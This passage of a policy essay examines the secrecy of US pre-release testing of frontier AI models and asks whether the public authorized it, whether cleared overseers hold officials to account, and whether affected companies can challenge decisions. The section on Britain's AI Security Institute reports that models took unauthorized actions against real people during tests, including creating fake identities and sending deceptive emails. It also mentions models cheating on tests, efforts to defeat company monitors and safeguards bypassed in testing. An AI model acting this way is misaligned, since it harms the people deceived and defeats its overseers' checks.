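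But the leading AI companies had a chance to object before Trump signed the order, while most citizens and their representatives did not. The companies reviewed an earlier draft, which would have given the government 90 days with each model. Michelle Nie, another of the annotators at the Center for a New American Security, writes that Trump reportedly withdrew that draft at the last moment after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, warned that it would slow the industry down. The final order allowed 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then commented on a draft of the framework. Officials need to hear what companies know, but the companies also got to negotiate the terms, while the public was only told the terms of the order and not those of the framework.

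An executive order also leaves the decision with the branch that keeps the information secret. Trump relied on his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no statute as the basis for testing models. He also specified that the order created no rights anyone could enforce against the government, so a citizen who thinks officials have exceeded it cannot sue them under the order.

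An executive order is not a lasting settlement either. Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on the day he took office in 2025. This was arguably responsive, since voters who disliked Biden's policy got rid of it by electing someone else. But a president can also loosen or tighten the secrecy rules between elections, without a vote.

Congress has passed no law on the testing, and its silence is weak evidence of approval because most members have not seen the framework. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days the public process and standards it uses to limit access to advanced models, and to put anything sensitive in a classified annex. They also asked it to work with Congress on a public and durable framework. These requests suggest that the senators did not believe they had already approved the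 rules.

The Senate voted in August to extend a related law until December 11, but an extension would not show that Congress had approved the secret framework. The 2015 law, which was due to expire on September 30, protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Under the same order as the framework, the government had set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. Officials said the clearinghouse depended on the 2015 law. But Protect Democracy points out that the law only shields those who share information and does not authorize anyone to run the clearinghouse. It has even less to do with testing models before release.

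The order therefore gives the classified benchmark limited authorization. An elected official openly stated that part of the testing would be secret, and people who object know whom to blame. But publicly authorized secrecy also requires the public and its legislators to have a part in approving it, and they had none.

### Whether a voluntary scheme needs authorization

One might reply that a voluntary scheme needs no authorization beyond the developer's consent. A company may show an unreleased product to whomever it likes and agree to keep the result secret. On this view, officials who accept the offer are not giving orders, so they do not need the authority to give them.

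It is unclear how freely developers give that consent. Caleb Withers, also writing for the Center for a New American Security, expects them to remember the "carrots and sticks" available to the government. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the designation was still in force. Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department issued the directive that took two Anthropic models off the market. Developers knew all this when they decided in August whether to volunteer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes much the same complaint.

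None of this proves that the government would punish a company for declining to take part. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to one of its models, and it may have done so because it wanted the help. A company can benefit when skilled government testers find a flaw before criminals do.

Developers could not consent on everyone else's behalf, even if they all joined willingly. The government and the developers choose which organizations get a covered frontier model early. Early access lets a bank find and repair weaknesses in its systems before attackers have comparable tools, but a bank that is passed over may not learn why. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the think tank's technology programme, objects that a handful of companies working with the government now decide which businesses, and even which countries, will be secure. Canada, Australia and New Zealand,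 all close US intelligence allies, did not get access to an earlier Mythos model until the week of the order.

Chilukuri also has the opposite worry, that a voluntary scheme leaves national security to the goodwill of a few companies. If the public had been asked, it might have demanded compulsory tests. Public consent matters even for a voluntary scheme, because the decision to make it voluntary is itself a policy that affects everyone.

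How much public authorization the testing needs probably depends on what officials do with the results. If they only tell the developer about a flaw, they are giving advice, and almost nobody would insist on a vote first. If they use the results to decide who may have a powerful model and who must wait, they are exercising public power over people who never agreed to it.

### The government's reasons

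The White House explained the programme's purpose in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), saying that the order would strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. These aims justify testing models, but they do not by themselves explain why the testing is secret.

The familiar reasons for hiding tests and scores are enough to justify keeping the benchmark secret. Published tasks could show adversaries what the NSA knows, and developers could aim to score just below a published threshold. Even critics of the programme accept some of these reasons.

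The reasons for withholding the framework are much less clear. Axios notes that Trump's order did not require officials to publish it, but that is not a reason to refuse. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, did not want to hear from outside researchers, or had some other motive.

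The government could have had respectable motives for secrecy. The text may describe how the government stores unreleased models, which could help someone steal them. A list of participants might reveal a company's plans for its next launch. Officials were also still discussing next steps with companies in August, and people often negotiate more easily in private. These reasons would justify cutting a few passages or delaying publication by some weeks, but they do not explain why the definition of a covered frontier model should be secret. Knowing that the government is interested in "state-of-the-art" closed models seems unlikely to help an attacker.

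The Wall Street Journal reported that the instruction to CAISI came amid fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A pause while officials worked out new procedures might have been prudent. Asked about the instruction, a White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

CAISI's later publications show that the government considers some results about cyberattacks safe enough to release. In its July assessment, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released in February, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. CAISI also published an account of its evaluations and methods. It has a fair reason to be more open about GLM-5.2, since anyone can download the model and run the same kind of test.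 That reason doesn't apply to an unreleased American model, but it largely does once the model goes on sale.

### Londoño's criticism and the companies left out

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that the government should not publish anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he thinks it can withhold those details without hiding the whole process. He sees no justification for withholding "relatively safe information", including the definition of a covered model and the criteria officials use to evaluate one.

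Londoño argues that an outside evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's claim that its model is safe. If the public doesn't know what the evaluators looked for or whether they were competent, people have to take the company's word, and now the White House's as well. They may suspect that a company's political friends or enemies determined whether its model was approved. Londoño also asks whether a company could still be liable for harm caused by a model the government had approved.

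The argument is strongest if the programme is meant to reassure the public. Trump's order gives it the narrower purpose of helping defenders secure important systems before attackers catch up, which the government could do even if nobody trusted the tests. Londoño would presumably answer that with the June directive, the government went further and decided whether a model may be on the market at all. His distinction is also incomplete, because criteria can be as vague as "national security risks" or as exact as a score, and he does not explain how exact they can be before they are unsafe to publish.

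Smaller companies have a more practical complaint. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were already worried about the government's lack of openness in early July. Companies that the White House did not brief in August then faced "a complicated choice about whether to opt in", according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They would be agreeing to terms that some of their largest competitors had read but they had not.

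The reported exclusion of open models spares their developers a review, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But some of these developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

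The White House briefed companies beyond the three biggest developers. An official told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies, and Forlini's sources said that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and a variety of smaller companies attended. But inviting more companies would address only the companies' exclusion, not the public's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, objected that the framework is the rulebook for keeping technology companies from endangering the public, and that it "doesn't work" if only those companies know what is in it.

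### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests many of the same companies' models and publishes more of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems. On average, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of human experience. Its testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

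The institute says that its report does not rank models or developers, and that it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A British voter can therefore learn how fast the danger is growing without learning how to exploit it. American officials could publish similar information from the classified benchmark, such as how many models they tested each year, how many passed the threshold, and how average scores had changed.

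The UK AISI sometimes publicly names the models it tests. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and that the actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The disclosure embarrassed the testers as well as the developers, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. That July it also published posts, listed on its website, about models cheating in its tests and about its attempts to defeat the monitors inside AI companies.

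The comparison has limits. The institute describes itself as a research organization that informs governments, whereas the American programme also helps to decide who gets a model early. An American bank could not learn from an average score why it did not get early access. The institute also chose what to put in its report, so the British public did not authorize the omissions just by receiving the rest. Still, the British example shows that a government can publish results about cyber risks without publishing the tests, which makes it harder to defend total silence about American models as necessary.

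### What would settle whether the public consented

Neither Londoño, the Congressional Research Service, nor Protect Democracy's complaint cites a poll on whether Americans accept classified testing of AI models. A poll would help, but it could not settle whether the public authorized the testing, because approval in a survey is not the same as authorization. People might well also want the government to keep dangerous test results secret but object to hiding the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

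A law would be much better evidence of public authorization. Representative Lori Trahan and her co-sponsors have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian framework, where she says people could see and question it. If Congress debated such a bill and openly voted to let officials classify the benchmark and threshold but publish the rest, it would be hard to deny that the public's representatives had agreed to the secrecy. For those who follow Thompson, a vote to keep the whole framework secret would also count if legislators had read it and explained to voters why it should stay secret. Those who think citizens are owed the rules themselves would still object.

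Publishing the framework would answer some narrower questions about what legal authority officials think they have, who chooses the trusted partners, and what happens to a developer who refuses. If developers can refuse without losing anything and the government only advises those who accept, the scheme needed little authorization, but if a company that refuses can lose its right to sell a model, Congress should have voted on the scheme before August.

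## Whether cleared overseers can hold officials to account for voters

If Congress had voted to keep the testing framework secret, Americans would have known whom to blame for the secrecy, but not whether officials then followed the framework. Somebody would have to read the classified results for them, and defenders of all three views rely on such a person. Thompson falls back on representatives who examine a policy in private, Lazar would show representatives secret evidence in a secure setting, and Mokrosinska relies on committees with opposition members. The overseer is usually a legislator, judge or inspector, and must be a cleared official, someone the government permits to see classified information.

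### Why voters might delegate the work

Sagar calls it mediation when citizens leave oversight to the legislature and the courts, which examine secrets behind closed doors. He accepts that mediation can be democratic, because some theories of democracy require only that citizens create the institutions that act for them. Just as voters elect a senator to judge budgets they will never read, they can elect her to judge test scores they are not allowed to see.

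Oversight by cleared legislators and judges is attractive in practice because it does not require publishing the evidence. If fifteen senators learn how a model broke a cipher and keep it to themselves, criminals are no better off. Legislators and judges also belong to a different branch of government from the officials who kept the secret, so they have less reason to cover up those officials' mistakes. They have staff and can spend longer on a difficult file than most voters would. In Bovens's chain of delegation, voters do not have to question the NSA themselves, as long as they can vote out representatives who question it badly.

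### Sagar's doubts

The executive controls the information that overseers receive. Sagar's example is the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping, which most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about from the news. One of them, Ron Wyden of Oregon, complained in 2006, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Sagar suspects that the more critics a committee contains, the less likely it is to hear about abuses.

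The lawsuits over the intelligence budget also showed a different weakness in judges, who rarely question the executive's claims that disclosure would cause harm. An appeals court explained in 2003 that it had "found it unwise to undertake searching judicial review". Judges reason that they lack an intelligence chief's knowledge of the whole picture. Robert Deyling, whom Sagar cites, found in 1992 that courts had sided with the government in nearly all of the hundreds of cases about classified information they had decided since 1974.

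Sagar concedes that a country could repair these defects by forcing agencies to share more or by creating special courts. He notes that legislators and judges in Germany, Norway and Canada already see more secret intelligence than their American counterparts. His deeper objection is that cleared overseers cannot tell the public what they learn. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that citizens could count on at least one legislator to be sharp enough to spot a conspiracy and honest enough to warn them. A secret committee cannot let a lone member give that warning, because if any member could publish a secret alone, entrusting the decision to the group would be pointless.

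The committee therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, presumably a majority vote. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while one from the other party may reveal whatever embarrasses him and hide whatever embarrasses itself. Sagar concludes that mediation moves the danger of abuse from officials to their overseers. He cites a 2006 Council of Europe report which found that some European governments had colluded in secret American renditions, the unlawful transfer of prisoners between countries, and that others had knowingly ignored them. Yet several of these countries had more extensive oversight than the United States.

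Sagar accepts that mediation by overseers may sometimes work well, but argues that citizens have no good reason to trust it because they will not know when it does. This standard may be too strict. People trust auditors and surgeons whose work they cannot follow, partly because of their past results. Trust in an overseer could likewise rest on evidence about the overseer, without revealing any secrets. But secret oversight seldom leaves a public record of that kind. The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records is one of the few programmes with a detailed public record, and most of that record became public only because of a leak.

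### The secret collection of phone records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk on the president's authority alone. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In May 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask a court for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to an authorized investigation.

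The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret, and it heard only from the government when it approved the bulk collection of phone records. It accepted that practically everyone's records were relevant to terrorism investigations because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. By the summer of 2013, fourteen of its judges had approved the collection 34 times, usually for 90 days at a time. No judge fully explained in writing why the law allowed it until that August, when the programme was already public.

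For almost three years, the judges were also mistaken about what they had approved. They had ordered the NSA to search the records only for phone numbers that it had specific reasons to link to terrorism. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of almost 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met that standard. In March, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He let the collection continue, but for about six months the NSA generally needed the court's approval before searching for a number.

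The intelligence committees of both houses knew about the programme, but other members of Congress depended on what the committees passed on to them. Section 215 was due to expire in 2010 and again in 2011, and each time the administration prepared a classified summary for members to read before they voted. In 2011 the Senate committee offered the summary to all senators, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives. Dozens of those representatives had first won their seats in 2010, so they had not been in Congress to read the earlier summary either. The House committee's staff later pointed out that representatives could have attended classified briefings.

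Wyden and Mark Udall of Colorado, who both sat on the Senate committee, tried to warn the public. On May 26, 2011, Wyden told the Senate that when Americans found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Udall gave a similar warning. Neither could say what the interpretation was, or even that it concerned phone records. The Constitution protected them from prosecution for anything they said on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have punished or expelled them for disclosing the secret. Anyone who heard the speeches learned only that two senators objected to a secret interpretation of a long law, which in Pozen's terms made the secret slightly shallower. The Senate voted 72 to 23 that day to extend the law.

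In March 2013, at a public hearing of the committee, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but Clapper let it stand in public. Committee members who knew about the programme knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules stopped them from saying so, and the hearing left the public worse informed than before.

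The public found out in June 2013, when the Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden had leaked. Clapper apologized to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer, but nobody prosecuted him and he kept his post until 2017.

### The oversight board and the appeals court

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members can see classified files, published its report on the phone records programme in January 2014. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters considered the government's reading of the law reasonable. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also found no evidence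 that the officials running the programme had acted in bad faith.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the collection went beyond what Congress had authorized. The judges rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215, because Congress could not have approved a programme that many of its members, and the whole public, did not know about. They did not decide whether the collection was also unconstitutional. The following month, Congress passed a law that ended the collection.

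Bovens's conditions for accountability are information, debate and judgment, and the table shows how each possible forum fared before the leak.

| Forum | Information | Debate | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Largely met | Members could question officials in private, but could not correct a false answer in public | They could have pressed for limits, but most members supported the programme |
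| Other members of Congress | Failed for many, especially in the House in 2011 | Failed for those who did not know what to ask | They voted on the law, many without knowing how the government used it |
| The secret court | Failed until 2009, because the NSA's account was wrong | Failed, because nobody argued against the government | Partly met when Walton restricted the searches |
| Voters | Failed | Failed | Failed |

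The failure to inform Congress and the voters did the most damage, because it left them barely able to use powers they already had. The lack of debate in court mattered too. Fourteen judges who heard only one side accepted a reading of the law that three appeals judges rejected after hearing both. Hearing both sides does not guarantee that result, though, since another New York judge had done so in 2013 and upheld the programme.

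### What the overseers achieved

The same history contains some of the best evidence for delegated oversight. Government lawyers reported the NSA's violations to the court, and Walton restricted the searches without revealing to terrorists how the programme worked. Wyden and Udall also say they spent much of 2011 pressing officials for proof that a separate programme, which collected Americans' email records in bulk, was useful. According to the senators, officials had none and shut it down that year. Voters did not hear of this until 2013. The senators may exaggerate their role in the decision, but if their account is right, secret oversight stopped a large surveillance programme.

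The overseers could also keep a secret. Wyden and Udall had strong views and legal immunity, yet the leak came from a contractor.

Snowden's documents revealed that the phone records programme existed, but they could not show whether it had caught anyone. The board could check the government's claims of success against the classified files and publish its conclusions. Wyden and Udall had also been able to see secrets in 2011, but they were not allowed to describe them. However, the board examined the programme only after the leak, when members of Congress asked it to, so nobody knows whether it would have exposed the programme unprompted. Its independence is also fragile. President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

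Sagar argues that democracies depend on leaks to discover abuses of secrecy. The phone records case fits his argument well, but it is only one case, and people study it because it went wrong and came to light. The public record leaves out programmes that overseers quietly corrected and abuses that nobody has discovered.

### Senators who cite the newspapers

Congress has been asking about the testing of AI models since June 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His source was the Wall Street Journal article of June 9. Budd supported the NSA's part in the programme but argued that open findings help other researchers, and he asked the two men to allow publication "to the extent possible".

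Budd had joined the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2025, so his reliance on a newspaper recalls Wyden's joke. But he may have known more than he cited. A senator can't cite a secret briefing in an open letter, but he can safely raise the same subject by citing a newspaper article. Voters who read the letter cannot tell whether the newspaper was his only source.

Budd chose his recipients well. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April. Budd was therefore asking two of the people in charge to explain an instruction that, according to the Journal, had come partly from Cairncross.

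Other members have also had to rely on journalists. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why the centre had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He cited press reporting, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

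### What Congress has seen

The public record shows few answers to the many requests for information. In September, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing framework and on how officials assess severe risks. His announcement did not give a date or name the officials who would attend (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). Nothing public shows whether the briefing took place. Three weeks later, two other Democratic senators wrote to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

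Opposition members can question officials but often cannot make them answer. In an August letter to Kratsios about a different research programme, the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) acknowledged that, as the minority, they lacked "the ability to compel you to be forthright via testimony at a hearing". The members with the strongest political reason to look for mistakes therefore have the least power to do so, much as Sagar feared.

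Lawmakers in both parties are concerned about AI safety, and seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on the subject are Republicans. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus plans to invite developers, experts and officials to brief members. But a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot compel anyone to appear. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for a subcommittee hearing on AI and encryption scheduled for December 10, none of whom worked for the government. Such witnesses can't answer for what the NSA did, though they can explain the danger to power stations.

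The NSA may be doing much more than the June order described. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the agency sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that the administration had been discussing the encryption problem with developers since the summer and had asked them to pause some of the work, though he thought the government's handling of that problem looked smart. He did not report whether anyone had told Congress.

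Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it would not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A member of the intelligence committees might know which account is right, and would then be in the position Wyden was in at the 2013 hearing.

The committees may well have heard more than the public record suggests. American law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But officials may not consider the testing of a company's product to be an intelligence activity, since they could describe it as ordinary cybersecurity. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the testing programme in the law.

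### The NSA's double role

Even a well-informed committee needs someone who can tell it whether the tests are any good. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside experts are in a position to catch the agency's mistakes, including a badly chosen threshold.

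The criticism is slightly too strong, because Trump told the treasury secretary and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency to develop the benchmark and set the threshold with the NSA director. But those two officials also belong to the executive, whereas even the phone records programme had a court that could refuse, though it rarely did.

As a check, Liu would have federally funded research centres, which already do classified work, assess the standards, while government agencies kept the final decision. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. An assessor could correct a technical mistake, but voters' representatives would be no better informed unless it also reported to Congress. *The strongest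 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House wants developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If those auditors examined only the companies, they would not inform Congress about the agency's work either.

### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department's centre might have given Congress a second opinion, since its staff have tested dozens of models, but its independence is now in doubt. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story on ABC News, two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

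The story rests on two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. But it is consistent with the October report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Neither story gives an example of a changed finding.

The centre was already poorly placed to resist pressure. The White House dismissed one director within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent agency has run the centre since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to give the centre enough money and expertise to test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated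 Approach*.

An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal one. If a law placed the centre under the White House, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. When staff formally answer to one department but in practice answer to another office, each can refer Congress's questions to the other. Presidential advisers also often refuse to testify, arguing that their advice to the president is confidential.

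### How voters could recognize good oversight

In 2008 voters would have seen much the same thing whether the intelligence committees were doing their job well or not at all. Members met in a secure room and then said that they took their duties seriously. Disagreement among overseers does give voters a clue, because a senator who issues a vague warning risks looking foolish, and Wyden and Udall turned out to be right. The letters of 2026 may be another clue, since members of both parties would have less need to write them if they were getting what they wanted privately. But politicians also write public letters to attract attention.

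Overseers could provide better evidence by publishing facts about their own work. A committee could state when officials first told it about a programme, how many members read the file, and how often officials refused its requests. Judge Walton could have announced in 2009, without mentioning phones, that an intelligence agency had broken his court's rules for almost three years and that he had restricted the agency. Either disclosure would have given voters a reason to press their representatives well before the leak.

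Such figures are easy to misread. A court that never refuses an application may be weak, or the government may be sending it only strong ones. Overseers might also start to take on easy cases so that they have successes to list in their annual report. The figures would be more informative if outsiders could sometimes check the decisions behind them. Rost rates US regulation of AI-based medical devices as strong on all three of Bovens's conditions. The regulator answers to advisory committees and Congress, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of harmful incidents and can recall a device. Doctors can therefore discover that it approved a device it should have rejected.

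Part of this would work for frontier models. Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test it and compare their results with what the government told Congress. If they keep finding dangers that officials missed, voters will have some reason to doubt those officials and the legislators who accepted their assurances. This check would not cover models that the government holds back or classified tests that outsiders cannot repeat. In those cases, voters would still need an overseer with the technical skill to recognize a bad test.

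### Records that could settle the dispute

A list of dates would settle much of the question of whether oversight of the AI programme worked. It would show when officials gave each committee the framework, when they reported the cryptographic weaknesses, and whether they disclosed any models they had rejected. Once the weaknesses were public, these dates would be of little use to an attacker. If the committees heard about the weaknesses in the summer and had a real chance to object to how officials handled them, delegated oversight was working even though the public knew nothing. If members learned of them on December 2 with everyone else, Sagar's first doubt was justified again.

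Finding out whether overseers generally make good use of what they learn would take more than dates. Someone would have to open a sample of old oversight files, including some from programmes that never caused a scandal, and compare what the overseers knew with what they did. Someone other than the executive would have to choose the files. Sagar warns that an administration may release its predecessors' secrets selectively, and he cites a 2001 order by George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Drawing the files at random, under a law that fixed the delay before release, would make selective release harder. Researchers could then estimate how often cleared overseers notice serious abuses and how often they stop them, which nobody can do from the cases that happened to leak.

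## Whether anyone outside can challenge a decision in time

Overseers cleared to see restricted evidence act for the whole public, so they may take little interest in one company's complaint. If officials stop a developer from selling a model, or pass over a bank for early access, the company may believe they made a mistake in its case. It will want to argue its own case to someone who can reverse the decision while a reversal would still matter.

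### Pettit on living under a government's power

Philip Pettit defines freedom as independence from arbitrary power. By his definition, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only for as long as the master allows it. The slave would count as free if freedom meant only being left alone. Citizens could be in the same position under a well-meaning government. They cannot escape its taxes and prohibitions, and in Pettit's view they stay free only if they share control over how it imposes them.

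Voting gives citizens some of that control, but a majority can elect a government that neglects everybody else, and elections don't let anyone vote against a particular decision. In an essay published in 2000, Pettit therefore compares citizens to authors at elections and to editors between them. An editor can object to a sentence and have the author reconsider it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he sets three conditions for this editorial role. Officials must decide for reasons that other people can examine, those affected must have a way to object, and a body must hear the objection and decide how to respond.

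A decision can be legitimate even if the people who challenge it lose. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit writes that the losers should be able to put the result down to tough luck rather than to someone's ill will. A bank that did not get early access to a model could see this as tough luck if it had read the criteria and watched officials apply them to its competitors. If the criteria are secret, the bank cannot rule out that a competitor got access through a friend in the White House.

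Pettit thinks a court or tribunal, away from popular pressure, handles some complaints better than the whole public would. His theory therefore seems to allow a judge to read secret evidence in private, as long as the challenger learns enough to make an argument.

### What secrecy takes from a challenger

Before people can challenge an official decision, they have to know that it exists and affects them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who wanted to contest a surveillance law because they could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. They could not prove this because the government kept its targets secret. A few months later, a leaked order showed that Verizon had to hand over phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue.

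The challenger also needs to know the grounds for the decision. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but did not require the government to disclose classified evidence. A developer whose model failed a secret test might use this ruling to demand the unclassified part of the file, but that part may contain almost nothing.

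Anthropic had both kinds of knowledge when it challenged the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, and it won in one of two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge found in August that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". A month later, a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. In both courts, the company got the hearing that Pettit asks for.

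Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds litigation software on frontier models, sued on June 23 over the export-control directive that had cut off two Anthropic models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Its founder, Arthur Rothrock, later declared that Legion had received no notice of the shutdown and that nobody had disclosed the criteria behind it. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored the company's access but removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide whether officials had been entitled to cut it off.

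American courts normally drop a case once the dispute has ended. They make an exception for official acts that are too brief to litigate and likely to affect the same party again. In 2016 the Supreme Court treated even two years as too brief, so an eighteen-day shutdown easily meets the first condition. To meet the second, Legion would have to show that it can expect another shutdown, but it cannot read the criteria it would need to show this.

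The choice of trusted partners is even harder to challenge. Rothrock says that Legion does not know whether its competitors are trusted partners and has no way to apply to become one. A company in that position may never learn that officials considered it, let alone why they preferred someone else. It also has no obvious place to bring a challenge, because Trump's order on AI testing created no rights that anyone can enforce.

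### Protect Democracy's request for the framework

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records and sue an agency that refuses. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the testing framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It asked for the same things about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The request was fairly easy to grant because it left out the classified benchmark and threshold, and the government had already gone through the framework with selected companies and called it unclassified.

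| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the midterms |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Protect Democracy requests the records | 88 |
| August 17 | The national cyber director's office replies that it will need more than 20 days | 78 |
| September 1 | Protect Democracy sues | 63 |
| September 15 | Protect Democracy narrows its request, and news appears of the first records, almost entirely redacted | 49 |
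| September 30 | Protect Democracy's proposed deadline for release passes | 34 |
| October 30 | The government withholds everything it found under the narrowed request | 4 |
| November 3 | Americans vote in the midterm elections | 0 |

In its complaint, Protect Democracy alleges that the executive branch has built a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and that hidden rules block the usual means of holding it to account. Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, the organization argues, and "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." No court has tested these allegations, and Protect Democracy is openly suspicious of this administration. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it supports rigorous testing of frontier models but accuses the government of having retaliated against AI companies before.

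The organization also asked for an injunction, a court order that would have forced the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and release what they could by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) concedes that such orders are uncommon in freedom-of-information cases, but it lists several in which judges made agencies move faster because the records would soon lose their value. In 2006, for example, one judge ordered that records of visitors to the White House and the vice president's residence be released before that year's midterms. Another ordered the release of records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings about it.

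Several people told the court what they could not do without seeing the framework. Josh Becker, a California state senator, wanted to know whether a state bill on AI standards would conflict with it, and wrote that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, said that investors can price in burdensome rules but not unknowable ones. Bohm has a financial interest in knowing the rules, but his complaint is still evidence that secrecy harms people outside the scheme.

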